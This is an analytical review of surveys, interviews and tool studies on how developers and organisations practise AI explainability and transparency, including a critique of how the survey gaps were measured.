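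Respondents to Kaggle's survey also rated explanation and fairness about equally important, but they explored model insights far more often than they looked for unfair bias. Almost 30% had never looked for unfair bias in a project, while 12% had never explored model insights. Fewer than 10% looked for unfair bias in more than half of their projects, whereas about 40% explored model insights in at least half. A likely reason is that understanding a model helps developers find mistakes and improve accuracy, while looking for unfair bias mostly benefits other people and often requires data about groups that the team doesn't have.

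The survey did not cover whether employers reward explanation, which would have helped to account for these figures. Its question about how respondents' organisations judged a model's success listed business goals, accuracy and unfair bias. Anyone whose employer also judged models by how well people could understand them had to choose "other".

#### The Canadian respondents

Shin, Bulut and Gierl (2020), in *Development Practices of Trusted AI Systems among Canadian Data Scientists*, examined the answers of the 604 Canadians in Kaggle's survey. About 12% said they did not use explanation techniques, and 9% said they did not explore or interpret model insights. Again, many more reported doing nothing about fairness, with about half saying they had never performed a task to make sure their algorithms were fair.

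Shin and colleagues then built a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which answers help predict others. In it, people under less time pressure reported fewer barriers to making their work reproducible and were more likely to use explanation techniques. People who used those techniques were more likely to interpret their models. Shin and colleagues concluded that data scientists with more time were more likely to follow good practices.

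This is plausible, but the data offer only weak support. Kaggle did not ask about deadlines or workloads, so the network measures time pressure by whether people said that making their work easier to reproduce was "too time-consuming". A data scientist with a relaxed schedule might tick that answer because they don't think reproducibility is worth a week of work. Some of the links may also arise because respondents in a hurry tick "none" for one question after another. Because everyone answered only once, the arrows can't establish that more time would lead anyone to explain more models.

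### Explaining models that never go into use

Kaggle's questions did not separate models that people use from models that developers try out and abandon, but Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024) asked about this difference directly in *Trustworthy AI in practice*. They put the same questions to 34 practitioners, 23 in a written survey and 11 in interviews of 45 to 90 minutes. They recruited through personal contacts and looked for people who knew at least the basics of trustworthy AI or had already worked on it. Fifteen of the 34 worked for companies with more than 500 employees, and 11 for companies with fewer than 50. The practitioners averaged two years of experience in AI.

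Baldassarre and colleagues gave respondents definitions of four principles: transparency, fairness, security and privacy. Eighteen people had encountered transparency in their projects, compared with 20 for privacy and 13 for fairness. The survey asked people why they cared about these principles rather than how important they found them. Twenty-seven agreed that they wanted to avoid legal violations, and 26 that they wanted to improve overall quality. Only 19 agreed that they wanted to keep users or avoid losing business, and eight disagreed.

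The most common method for preventing problems was to choose the algorithm whose decisions could best be explained. One interviewee used only interpretable ("white box") models, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. Choosing the most explainable algorithm was especially common in medium-sized companies, where 63% of participants (only five of eight people) said they always did it.

It is less clear how many used post hoc explanations. Baldassarre and colleagues list them among the most used strategies in their summary of findings, but describe them as infrequently used in their discussion. Participants also rated imaginary tools. Among those for preventing problems, they most valued one that would generate an explanation of a model after its creation. SHAP and LIME had been doing roughly this for years. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that practitioners may not know these tools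 well, or that the tools may not suit their problems, and either would be consistent with infrequent use.

Many of the practices were for systems that never reached users. Nineteen of the 34 participants said that only 1% to 30% of the AI projects they had developed went into production, and one said that at least 90% did. Most participants worked on trustworthiness during design and development, but very few did during deployment.

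This affects how to interpret reports of good practice. Suppose a team at the bank develops ten loan models, chooses a readable algorithm for each and puts two into use. A developer on that team can truthfully say that they always choose the most explainable algorithm. But eight of those choices affected no applicants, and they were probably easier to make because they didn't require giving up accuracy in a system that earned money. Researchers would have to ask about the two models in use to learn what developers do when explainability requires that sacrifice.

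Participants found it hard to fix problems even when they knew about them. Half of them (17) said their team had found a problem with trustworthiness and not fixed it. Another 12 said the team had fixed the problem itself, and five said a third party had handled it. The question covered all four principles, so we don't know how many of the unfixed problems involved transparency. Twelve people also answered a question about why the problem hadn't been fixed. Seven said the solution would take too long, six said it would probably make the system perform worse, and none said the team didn't know what to do.

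The sample is small, and the researchers chose participants for their knowledge of the subject. A broader sample would probably include more developers who had never looked for such problems and so didn't know of any to fix. A low rate of known but unfixed problems is therefore not always a good sign.

### The gap between importance and availability

For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people about generative AI between October 2025 and April 2026: 250 end-users, 94 builders and 56 policymakers. The builders included technical developers and members of product teams who put generative AI into products. Respondents came from 27 countries, though about a third lived in the United States and another third in South Africa.

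Smith and colleagues described 13 transparency features. Six of them are features that people may see while using a system:

- a label stating that AI produced the content
- an explanation in plain language
- an indication of how confident the system is
- a statement of what the system should and should not be used for
- citations of sources
- the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that guides a chatbot's responses

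The other seven concern how an organisation builds and oversees the system: information about training data, public documentation, reports on social and environmental impacts, independent audits, benchmarks, privacy information, and a way to complain or ask for a review.

Respondents rated the importance of each feature from 1 to 5. They then said whether the feature was available in the generative AI tool they had used most recently or one they used regularly, with "yes", "no" and "unsure" as the possible answers. Smith and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage who said the feature was available. On the usual conversion, in which a rating of 1 becomes 0 and a rating of 5 becomes 100, the calculation is:

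importance = (average rating − 1) ÷ 4 × 100

availability = "yes" answers ÷ ("yes" answers + "no" answers) × 100

gap = importance − availability

Builders averaged 83.7 for importance, which corresponds to a rating of about 4.3 out of 5, and 65.1 for availability. The other groups gave similar importance ratings but reported lower availability:

| | Builders | Policymakers | End-users |
|---|---|---|---|
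| Average importance (0 to 100) | 83.7 | 83.2 | 81.9 |
| Average availability (%) | 65.1 | 60.2 | 46.9 |
| Difference between these averages | 18.6 | 23.0 | 35.0 |
| Gap for confidence indicators | 29 | 30 | 55 |
| Aware of or had used model cards (%) | 76 | 70 | 32 |
| Aware of or had used system cards (%) | 73 | 68 | 29 |
| Said current practices reflect their needs "very well" (%) | 53 | 49 | 28 |

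Smith and colleagues give two other values for the builders' average gap, 17 in the main text and 19.4 in the note to a figure. Neither equals the 18.6 obtained by subtracting one average from the other. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but one possible reason is that averaging over features and averaging over people give different results when some answers are missing. The discrepancy matters little for the main result, because all three values are well below the gap for end-users. They also all fall within the plausible range for the true average, which is about 13 to 26 given the standard error of 3.2 on the 19.4 value.

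The builders' smallest gap was 7 points, for privacy information. Eight other features had gaps between 10 and 20 points, and four had gaps above 20. Confidence indicators (29 points), training data and system prompts had some of the largest gaps, both for builders and for every other group. Builders often find it no easier than policymakers to learn how certain a model is about an answer or what data went into the model. Policymakers' smallest gap was 4 points, for citations, while end-users' smallest was 20, for statements of what a system should be used for.

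Smith and colleagues attribute the difference between groups to power. They argue that builders have more influence over which transparency features companies create, so those features suit builders better. The results fit this explanation, but Smith and colleagues also suggest a simpler one that fits, which is that builders were better at finding and interpreting information available to everyone. About 80% of builders said that privacy information was available in their tool, compared with 66% of end-users, yet many of these people probably used the same popular chatbots, with the same privacy policies. Builders may also use different tools, such as developer versions with fuller documentation. The survey can't separate these possibilities, because it recorded what people believed was available and nobody checked the tools.

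### How far to trust the gap

The 18.6-point gap shows how satisfied builders are as customers of other companies, not how far their own practice falls short of what they value. Builders answered the availability question about tools they used rather than systems they had built. A developer at the bank, for example, might have been thinking of a chatbot that helps with writing code. If that chatbot gives no indication of its confidence, the developer's answer increases the gap, even if the bank's own product does give one. The gap can also be small for a developer whose product discloses nothing, if the chatbot is well documented. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky came closer to measuring builders' own practice, because they asked what information builders themselves provided.

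#### People who did not know

Smith and colleagues left "unsure" answers out of the availability figures because such an answer could mean that the person had never looked for the feature, didn't understand it or couldn't remember. Leaving them out made little difference for features that people see while using a system, where between 10 and 35 of the 400 respondents were unsure. It made a large difference for some other features, including independent audits (121 unsure), information on training data (112) and public documentation (97).

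Suppose, for example, that 60% of the 279 people who answered the question about audits said "yes". Smith and colleagues' method would put availability at 60%, but the true figure would be 42% (167 of 400) if none of the other 121 people's tools had been audited and 72% (288 of 400) if all of them had. This 30-point range is larger than the builders' average gap.

One could argue for counting the "unsure" answers as "no", because ISO/IEC's definition of transparency requires information to reach people, and a user who has never heard of an audit hasn't received that information. Counting this way would make the gaps larger, mainly for audits, training data and documentation. But the published counts of "unsure" answers combine all three groups, and builders may have known more than end-users did, so we can't work out how far the builders' 65.1% would fall.

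#### Subtracting a percentage from a rating

A more basic problem is that importance and availability are different kinds of quantity. An importance score of 75 means that people gave an average rating of 4 out of 5, while an availability score of 75 means that three out of four people said they had the feature. Putting both on a scale from 0 to 100 does not give them the same unit.

Some invented cases show what can go wrong:

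| Everyone's rating | Importance | Availability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 out of 5 | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 4 out of 5 | 75 | 75% | 0 |
| 3 out of 5 | 50 | 80% | −30 |

In the second case the gap is zero, although a quarter of the people lack a feature they consider important. The gap is larger in the first case, even though fewer people lack the feature. The third case appears to show too much transparency, but one person in five lacks a feature they consider moderately important. A gap of zero therefore doesn't mean that everyone has what they want, and a gap of 18.6 has no natural interpretation by itself.

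Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a gap is uncertain because the two measures are different. They adapted the method from importance-performance analysis, a marketing research technique that normally rates performance by degree too. A yes-or-no question can't capture degree, so a chatbot that adds "I reviewed several sources" to its answers and one that sets out its reasoning in detail might both get a "yes" for explanations.

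Importance ratings also varied little, with averages between 3.97 and 4.75 out of 5 across all features and groups. Because of this ceiling effect, most of the variation in the gaps comes from availability.

Comparisons between groups are more reliable than the size of any single gap, which comes from subtracting unlike quantities. Builders and end-users gave almost the same importance ratings, so their gaps differ mainly because availability was 18 points higher for builders, a comparison that uses only percentages. Smith and colleagues also found a difference when they asked directly how well current transparency practices reflected people's needs, with 53% of builders answering "very well", compared with 28% of end-users. People with larger gaps also tended to be less satisfied (a correlation of −0.50), so the gap seems to capture something about respondents' experience.

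#### Knowing about cards and choosing between features

Some seven years after Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, only about three-quarters of the builders knew of them or had used them. Slightly fewer knew of system cards. Builders who knew about system cards gave them an average of 80 out of 100 for usefulness, compared with 69 among end-users who knew about them. The question covered awareness and use together, so it doesn't show how many builders had written a card or recently read one. It also doesn't show whether the cards that developers publish contain much useful information.

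Awareness among builders in general may be lower than 76%. Smith and colleagues write in the main text that they recruited builders mainly through Prolific, but in an appendix they write that they recruited mainly through their own professional networks. Because the researchers study transparency, builders in their networks are more likely than others to have heard of model cards.

Smith and colleagues also asked respondents to pick the two things that mattered most to them in using AI tools. All three groups favoured accuracy and privacy. Builders chose understanding how a tool works more often than end-users did, but it was not among the builders' top two.

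Another question, closer to a decision that builders make at work, asked them to imagine that their team was selecting a generative AI model for a customer chatbot and to choose the three kinds of transparency that would be most useful. A majority (55%) chose support for plain-language explanations, 48% chose confidence indicators and 31% chose information about training data. Only 13% chose independent audits, and 12% chose public documentation, which a model's developer is supposed to publish.

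The task seems to have influenced builders' answers. In an earlier scenario, in which a chatbot answered a factual question about the magnetic North Pole, 56% of builders chose at least one feature concerning how an organisation builds or oversees its system. When they had to select a model for their own product, 77% did. Part of this increase may have occurred because the second scenario left out AI labels and system prompts, so builders who would have chosen those had to pick something else. But the share who chose statements of what a model should and should not be used for also rose, from 15% to 38%. A team that puts another company's model into its own product has a practical reason to want such a statement, since its customers will complain if the model fails at a task it was never meant to do.

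## Company surveys of explainability risk and mitigation

Most organisations that use AI rely on systems they did not develop. In Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), a survey of 418 organisations that use AI or are introducing it, 67% used systems from outside vendors and 34% built their own. Consultancies and market researchers regularly survey such companies about AI risks. Their figures for explainability are much lower than developers' ratings of its importance. In one recent international survey, 36% of organisations considered explainability a relevant risk and 23% were actively mitigating it.

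### Managers answering for whole organisations

Developers who answer a survey usually describe their own opinions and projects, but in a company survey, one manager answers for the whole company. A risk manager at a bank might know that the bank has a policy on explaining credit refusals, but not whether the credit team follows it. The same manager might never have heard that the team has used SHAP for years. Company surveys can therefore overstate or understate what developers do.

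The respondents are often senior. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Of the roughly 1,500 respondents who used AI in their own work, 44% were top executives such as chief technology officers, and 28% were other executives or senior managers. Only 13% were individual contributors, the group most likely to include working developers. Fifth Quadrant surveyed only people with significant influence over their organisation's AI strategy, and 9% of them were heads of analytics, AI or data science.

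Company surveys also tend to ask about risk instead of importance. A manager may value explainability highly and still not consider it a risk, for example if the company uses AI only to draft marketing emails. So managers don't necessarily care less than developers, even though 36% of organisations call explainability a relevant risk while 76% of the developers surveyed by Baldwin and colleagues called transparency and explainability at least moderately important.

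Companies that buy their AI also have different ways to act on the risk. If the bank had bought its credit model, it could not replace the several hundred trees with a readable formula. It could demand explanations from the vendor, have staff review refusals or choose another vendor. A manager might report any of these steps as mitigation, even though no developer at the bank had explained the model's decisions.

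### The AI Index survey

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index every year. The latest edition's chapter *Responsible AI* (2026) includes a survey of business leaders that the AI Index ran with McKinsey. The chapter labels the results 2025, but McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) calls it the 2026 survey and dates the fieldwork to December 2025 and January 2026. About 500 organisations took part, none of them in China. The respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or investment decisions.

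Stanford HAI compares the share of respondents who "considered relevant" each of 15 risks with the share whose organisations "actively mitigated" it. These are the results for nine of the most widely recognised risks, with the last column dividing the second figure by the first:

| Risk | Considered relevant | Actively mitigated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 0.96 |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 0.85 |
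| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 0.84 |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 0.81 |
| Intellectual property infringement | 51% | 40% | 0.78 |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | 0.66 |
| Organisational reputation | 37% | 29% | 0.78 |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 0.64 |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 0.73 |

Explainability has the lowest ratio in the table. Among all 15 risks, only environmental impact and national security had lower ratios, and few respondents considered either relevant. By these figures, the gap between awareness and mitigation is larger for explainability (13 points) than for intellectual property (11) and privacy (10), which McKinsey's article singles out as having especially large gaps.

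If both percentages describe the same organisations, at least 13% of them considered explainability risk relevant but did not mitigate it, which is more than a third of those that considered it relevant. The share is higher if some organisations mitigated the risk without considering it relevant, perhaps because a customer's contract required explanations.

The survey does not list transparency as a separate risk. The chapter defines transparency and explainability separately, but the chart labels the answers only "Explainability", and some respondents may have taken that word to include disclosure. The chapter's main figure for transparency comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an audit of AI companies. The average score on the index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025.

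#### A small decline

The chapter's 2024 figures for explainability are slightly higher, at 40% for relevance and 26% for mitigation. They come from an earlier wave of the survey, which covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, according to McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*. With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a change of up to about five points, even if both samples were random.

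The list of risks also changed. The second wave added "autonomous/unintended system actions" and "resource misuse". In the first wave, a manager who worried that an AI agent might do something nobody could account for had to choose explainability or another loose match, but the second wave offered a closer one. Eight of the 13 risks on both lists became less widely recognised, while recognition of inaccuracy as a risk rose by 14 points. Attention may have shifted towards whether AI agents get things right.

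Over the same period, the share of organisations without any responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%, but the share mitigating explainability risk stayed the same or fell slightly. Companies can evidently adopt a general policy without doing any work on explanations.

### McKinsey's annual survey

In McKinsey's 2024 survey on the state of AI, 40% of respondents identified explainability as a key risk in adopting generative AI, but only 17% were working to mitigate it, according to McKinsey's *Building AI trust*.

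The first figure matches the AI Index survey's 40% for 2024, but the second is nine points below its 26%. This may be partly because the 17% covers only generative AI. A bank might have explained its credit scores for years but have nothing similar for a new chatbot. The AI Index survey also went to people who work on AI governance and risk, who are more likely than other managers to know about mitigation and perhaps keener to report it, since it is their job. The nine-point gap between these two surveys by the same consultancy is larger than the change between the two waves of the AI Index survey, so differences in respondents and questions may affect the results more than a year of progress does.

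McKinsey's *The state of AI* found that larger organisations were much more likely than others to manage cybersecurity and privacy risks from generative AI, but no more likely to address the accuracy or explainability of its output. Larger companies usually have more money and specialists, so if a lack of these were the main obstacle to explaining AI output, one would expect them to be ahead on explainability too.

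#### The 2025 and 2026 editions

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) surveyed 1,993 people in June and July 2025. The share of respondents reporting efforts to mitigate explainability risk and several other risks had grown significantly since 2022, according to IDM's *McKinsey*, a news article on the results. Organisations were addressing four AI risks on average, up from two. This is the best evidence in these surveys of progress over several years, though companies also used AI much more widely by 2025 and so had more reason to address its risks.

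In this edition, 51% of respondents also reported at least one negative consequence of AI. Goraka's *The State of AI in 2025 Highlights Agents, Innovation, and Transformation Challenges*, another summary, describes explainability as a risk that organisations often experienced but did not commonly address. IDM's article lists the most common consequences as inaccuracy (30%), cybersecurity (10%) and regulatory compliance (8%), and does not include explainability. The two summaries are hard to reconcile, so the claim that explainability problems were common in 2025 deserves less weight than the percentages for 2024.

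Experiencing a problem is also different from considering it a risk. A bank may worry about being unable to tell a regulator why it refused an applicant, even if this has never happened. The 2025 finding and the 40% from 2024 therefore don't form a trend, although both concern explainability.

The 2026 edition, based on a survey of 1,719 participants in May and June, doesn't continue it either. Its main text has no figure for explainability. One exhibit lists explainability among the risks organisations were working to mitigate, but doesn't show how many considered it relevant. The exhibit also gives no overall figure, only separate ones for 92 "high performers", which attributed at least 5% of their operating profit and "significant" value to AI, and 1,429 others. Tinkoff and colleagues report that high performers were mitigating more risks. This could mean that managing risk helps companies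 profit from AI, or that companies profiting from AI have more systems to worry about and more money to spend on them.

### Australia's Responsible AI Index

Fifth Quadrant, a market research company, asked Australian organisations both how well they thought they were doing and which of 45 specific practices they had adopted. The government's National AI Centre sponsored the survey, which ran in April and May 2025. The organisations had at least 20 employees, and the respondents came from a commercial panel. These are the items closest to transparency and explainability:

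| What respondents reported about their organisation | Share |
|---|---|
| It can "transparently show and explain how algorithms work" | 76% |
| High confidence in its explanations of AI decisions and ways to contest them | 57% |
| High confidence in how it informs people about its use of AI | 54% |
| It has documented the AI development process comprehensively | 49% |
| It has produced materials explaining the AI's inputs and decision-making | 42% |
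| It has informed stakeholders about its use of AI | 41% |
| It has a formal process for challenging AI decisions | 36% |
| It has recourse mechanisms in case an AI system harms the public | 30% |
| It has publicly reported its systems' capabilities, limits and appropriate uses | 25% |
| It has assessed vendors' performance claims for third-party or black-box models | 21% |

Of the organisations surveyed, 76% said they could explain their algorithms and 42% had produced explanatory materials, so at least 34%, or about 140 organisations, said they could explain their algorithms but had not produced materials. The difference was larger among the 70 organisations with the lowest overall scores, where 63% said they could explain their algorithms and 19% had produced materials.

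Some of these organisations may have been right. A small lender with a simple scoring formula could explain it to anyone who asked, without having written anything down. But a company would probably struggle to explain an algorithm that it had neither built nor examined. Of the respondents' organisations, 67% used AI from vendors and only 21% had assessed vendors' claims, so fewer than a third of those using vendors' AI had checked what they were told.

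#### Confidence and implementation

Fifth Quadrant also calculates a "confidence-implementation gap" for each area. For explanations and contestability, it subtracts the 30% of organisations with recourse mechanisms from the 57% with high confidence, which gives a gap of 27 points. But the confidence question covered both explaining decisions and letting people contest them, while recourse mechanisms concern only what happens after harm. The gap would be 15 points using the share that had produced explanatory materials, or 21 points using the share with a formal process for challenges.

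Explainability was a relative strength by another measure. Explanatory materials were the second most common of the 45 practices, and explainability and contestability together scored 10 out of 20, the highest of the index's five areas. But in the AI Index survey, explainability was among the risks that organisations followed through on least. Differences in wording may explain much of the gap between these results. An organisation with one short guide to a chatbot can say it has "developed supporting materials", but a manager would probably expect more before reporting that a risk is being actively mitigated.

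The index scores, which averaged 43 out of 100, also include planned practices. An organisation gets two points for each practice it has adopted and one for each it plans to adopt, so a company that has adopted none but plans to adopt them all would score 50.

Some 67% of managers surveyed called greater transparency towards users a high or very high priority for the next 12 months, but similar shares, between 62% and 70%, said the same of each of the other nine areas. This resembles developers' tendency to call every principle important. Managers were more divided when asked about their concerns, with 37% significantly or very concerned about a lack of transparency around decisions and 36% reporting little concern.

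Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports later results from nearly 250 organisations that assessed themselves with an online version of the index. Their average score was 44, and Fifth Quadrant takes the closeness to the earlier average of 43 as a sign that the figure fairly represents the country. The results for individual practices match much less closely. In the self-assessments, 53% of organisations had engaged their leadership on responsible AI, compared with 28% in the 2025 survey, while 21% had recourse mechanisms, compared with 30%. Samples with different practices can have the same average score, and organisations that seek out a self-assessment are unlikely to be typical.

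### Why a company might not act

The AI Index survey doesn't show how serious respondents thought each risk was. A company might consider explainability relevant but expect an unexplained output to cost it little, and so spend its money on security. This could be sensible for a film service but probably not for a bank, and the published percentages combine both kinds of company. Researchers would need to ask about the consequences of a particular system's decisions to tell neglect from a reasonable choice.

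Other companies may want to act but not know how. In the AI Index survey, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to responsible AI in general, 48% named limited resources and 38% named technical limitations. Only 14% named a lack of executive support, but respondents were often executives themselves, and developers may describe their managers' priorities differently.

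The organisations behind these surveys also have a commercial interest in the gap between opinion and practice. McKinsey advises companies on AI, and its article on the 40% and 17% figures recommends hiring specialists, buying tools and setting up a centre of excellence for explainability. Fifth Quadrant ends its article on the self-assessments by inviting readers to explore its work on responsible AI. This interest is a reason to prefer the underlying percentages to the headlines, and to check which practice a consultancy has chosen to compare with which opinion. It is no reason to think that either company invented its results, and both publish low figures alongside flattering ones.

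## Interviews and tool studies of explainability work

Surveys of developers and companies show how many people report doing something about explainability, but they leave out most of what the work involves. Interviews give more detail, and in one study researchers watched data scientists use explanation tools on a model with known faults. Most of this research concerns models that make predictions from tables of data, like the bank's credit scorer, rather than chatbots.

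### Explanations for engineers

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. About 20 of them were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not use explanation tools. Fiddler Labs, a start-up that makes such tools, asked them what they found hardest about their work and whether explanations would help. Most struggled to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs, and one suspected that five features might work as well as 60. Several worried that the data reaching a live model would drift from the training data. Financial companies wanted help with the internal audits that regulation requires, and some companies wanted to give customers reasons for decisions.

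The other 30 or so people described how their organisations already used explanations. The most common method was to score how much each feature mattered to a prediction, usually with Shapley values, which SHAP computes. Machine learning engineers and researchers were the most frequent users, and they mainly used the scores to check models before launch. Experts such as loan officers and content moderators were the next most frequent. Of the eight examples of explanations in use that Bhatt and colleagues list, five were for engineers, three were for loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators, and none was for loan applicants or anyone else affected by the model's decision.

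Debugging can still help those people. An engineer at the bank might discover that the loan model relies heavily on the time of day an application arrived, and remove that feature. Future applicants would get fairer decisions, but those the bank refused would still have no explanation.

Most of these 20 or so organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice in AI, so they were probably more interested than other organisations in explaining their models. If they rarely gave explanations to the people their models affected, other companies at the time probably did so even less often.

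### Working without a standard method

For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Eight of the practitioners were data scientists, and all had at least two years' experience with AI. The researchers found them through personal contacts and referrals.

Their daily work varied. One data scientist tested how much each feature contributed to a model and wrote up the results in plain language. Another built custom dashboards for different audiences because no existing product met the need. A third gave clients "what if" explanations, which describe how the output would change if an input changed. Several used SHAP, and one also used LIME.

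Habiba and colleagues list eight of the 14 people as having no standard practice for explanations. These eight had to work out what to do on each project, though two of them used SHAP values or similar scores. Standard practices were least common for explanations to end users, a group that here includes clients and business teams. Five of the seven people who described such explanations had no standard practice.

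The interviews covered both the difficulties of explaining models and the qualities that explanations might put at risk. These were the most common answers:

| Difficulty or conflict | People who mentioned it (of 14) |
|---|---|
| Communicating with non-technical people | 10 |
| Explanations may weaken security or privacy | 9 |
| No standard approach to follow | 7 |
| Explainability may cost accuracy | 7 |
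| The model is hard to understand even for its developers | 6 |
| Explanations may slow the system or use more resources | 6 |

The interviewers asked directly about such conflicts, so the nine people who mentioned security or privacy may never have withheld an explanation for that reason. The table is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how often each problem stops them.

### Data scientists using the tools

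Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists could use explanation tools to find faults (*Interpreting Interpretability*, 2020). They first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a task for 11 others at a large technology company.

The task used data from the 1994 US census and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For 10% of the high earners, the researchers replaced the person's age with 38, the average for the whole dataset, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. The model therefore learned that people aged 38 were unusually likely to be high earners, and a chart of the effect of age had a spike at 38.

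The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two tools. Five people used SHAP to explain a model made of many decision trees. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which is interpretable by design. Like the bank's logistic regression, a GAM adds up a separate contribution from each feature, but a contribution can follow a curve instead of a straight line. A developer can plot each curve and read it directly. The two models were about equally accurate.

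Participants received a printed tutorial on their tool, explored the data and the model, and answered ten questions. Six of the questions each concerned one of the problems:

| Problem | How it appeared in the task | People who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | Would a model trained on 1994 data work today? | 10 |
| Too few examples to learn from | How could one improve the model, judging by 20 of its mistakes? | 8 |
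| Badly filled missing values | Age set to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Redundant features | Two columns with the same information on education | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as separate jobs | 1 |

The 11 participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems. This may overstate how well they did, because the questions practically pointed out the two problems that most people noticed. The other four were faults in the data, and participants noticed them in 11 of 44 possible cases. The scoring was also generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing.

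They were nevertheless confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant saw the spike at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Some trusted the tools because they were popular. By contrast, two people made little use of their tool, one of them after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its scores.

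#### A larger test with altered charts

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. The survey used the same data, models and tools, but respondents saw ready-made charts and could not explore the data themselves. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important.

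People who saw the altered charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they were paying some attention to the content. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model just as ready for deployment. Across all versions, about two-thirds of respondents rated the model on the "ready" side of the scale.

Each chart had an axis for a score, such as a SHAP value. Depending on the chart, only 1.9% to 5.6% of respondents accurately described what the score meant, and about half didn't understand it at all. Many thought the score was the model's prediction. In the loan example, this would mean reading the +0.175 for debt as a 17.5% risk of default, when the applicant's predicted risk was 40%.

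Neither part of the study included a group that worked without a tool, so these results don't show that the tools do harm. Developers who know their data and have colleagues to check their work might notice more than people given an unfamiliar census file. Respondents who read the charts more accurately tended to be more confident that they understood them (a correlation of 0.49). Respondents who had used machine learning for longer read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. People who used the GAM read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, which supports Rudin's case for interpretable models.

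The study shows that using an explanation tool is weak evidence of understanding a model. Kaggle's survey counted people who used such methods, and a company survey may count running SHAP as mitigation. A bank could truthfully report that its developers run SHAP on every model, even if each model had a fault like the spike at 38 and a developer had looked at the chart and decided it made sense.

### Specialists with little faith in explanations

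In a study for Mozilla, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky found much more scepticism among people who specialised in transparency. All 52 survey respondents worked on transparency in some way, and most spent 20% to 50% of their working time on it. The researchers also interviewed seven builders.

Of the 19 respondents who answered a question about whether they trusted explanation methods, none fully trusted them, 12 distrusted them outright and seven were sceptical or unsure. Respondents complained that some tools gave misleading or wrong explanations, were hard to use, or lost information by simplifying the model. One said that people wanted to be seen using explainability "without really understanding it".

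Experience could explain why this result differs from the overconfidence that Kaur and colleagues observed, since specialists have had more opportunity to see explanations fail. But the group had only 19 people, and anyone who gets that far through a 48-question survey may be unusually committed or frustrated, so the result is weak evidence of how many ordinary developers trust SHAP.

Respondents worked on transparency mainly to debug models and make them more accurate. They mostly explained their systems to clients, colleagues and managers. None of the 26 people who reached the relevant part of the survey described giving information to watchdogs, and none of the respondents were working on information for the general public. Only one respondent answered a question about what builders currently provided to people affected by a model's decisions, and said that such people generally can't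 debug a system.

Builders did not always use the methods they thought best. They often gave clients model cards, but the 16 people who ranked ways of informing clients put model cards last. They ranked dashboards highly, but none of their organisations offered one.

Of the 52 respondents, 31 could veto decisions about AI and 21 could only advise. A veto may be of limited use when leaders rarely make transparency a priority, because it lets someone stop a launch but doesn't give them staff or time to build a better explanation. Most developers probably have less authority than these respondents, so they find it even harder to act on what they value.

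#### Helpful, but hard to check

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a more recent survey, which asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used post hoc explanations. Fifteen said the method had helped significantly in achieving their goals, 11 said moderately, five said slightly and one said not at all. Two answered that the question did not apply.

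But 15 people reported that they had not known how to check the quality of the explanations. At least seven of them must have been among the 26 who found explanations at least moderately helpful (26 + 15 − 34 = 7). Eight of the 34 had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed they were correct because they matched expectations.

An explanation can be both wrong and helpful. A misleading chart may lead an engineer to recheck the data and find a real fault. A rejected loan applicant who is given a wrong explanation can't recheck the data, and may spend a year paying off a debt that had little to do with the decision. Success in debugging is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is good enough to give to the public. Of the 34 respondents, 21 had intended their explanations for machine learning researchers and practitioners, 17 for experts in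 other fields and 10 for non-experts.

The sample represents research better than commercial practice, since 24 respondents came from academia and only six from industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. They also heard from nine people who used only interpretable models, of whom seven reported significant help and two moderate help. Rudin is one of the paper's authors, and nine people are too few to show that interpretable models serve people better.

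### Has practice improved?

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, running up to August 2025, and describe a clear change over time, which can help show whether the gap between ratings and practice is closing. In studies published before 2022, developers mostly improvised their explanations, and even practitioners with experience in explainable AI had to invent their own methods. Since 2023, more studies have described companies that set explicit goals for explainability, audit their models internally and assign the work to particular people.

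Documentation changed in a similar way. Earlier studies often found that teams kept incomplete records of this work or none at all. More recent studies describe standard procedures and staff responsible for them, and good documentation now counts towards some practitioners' performance targets.

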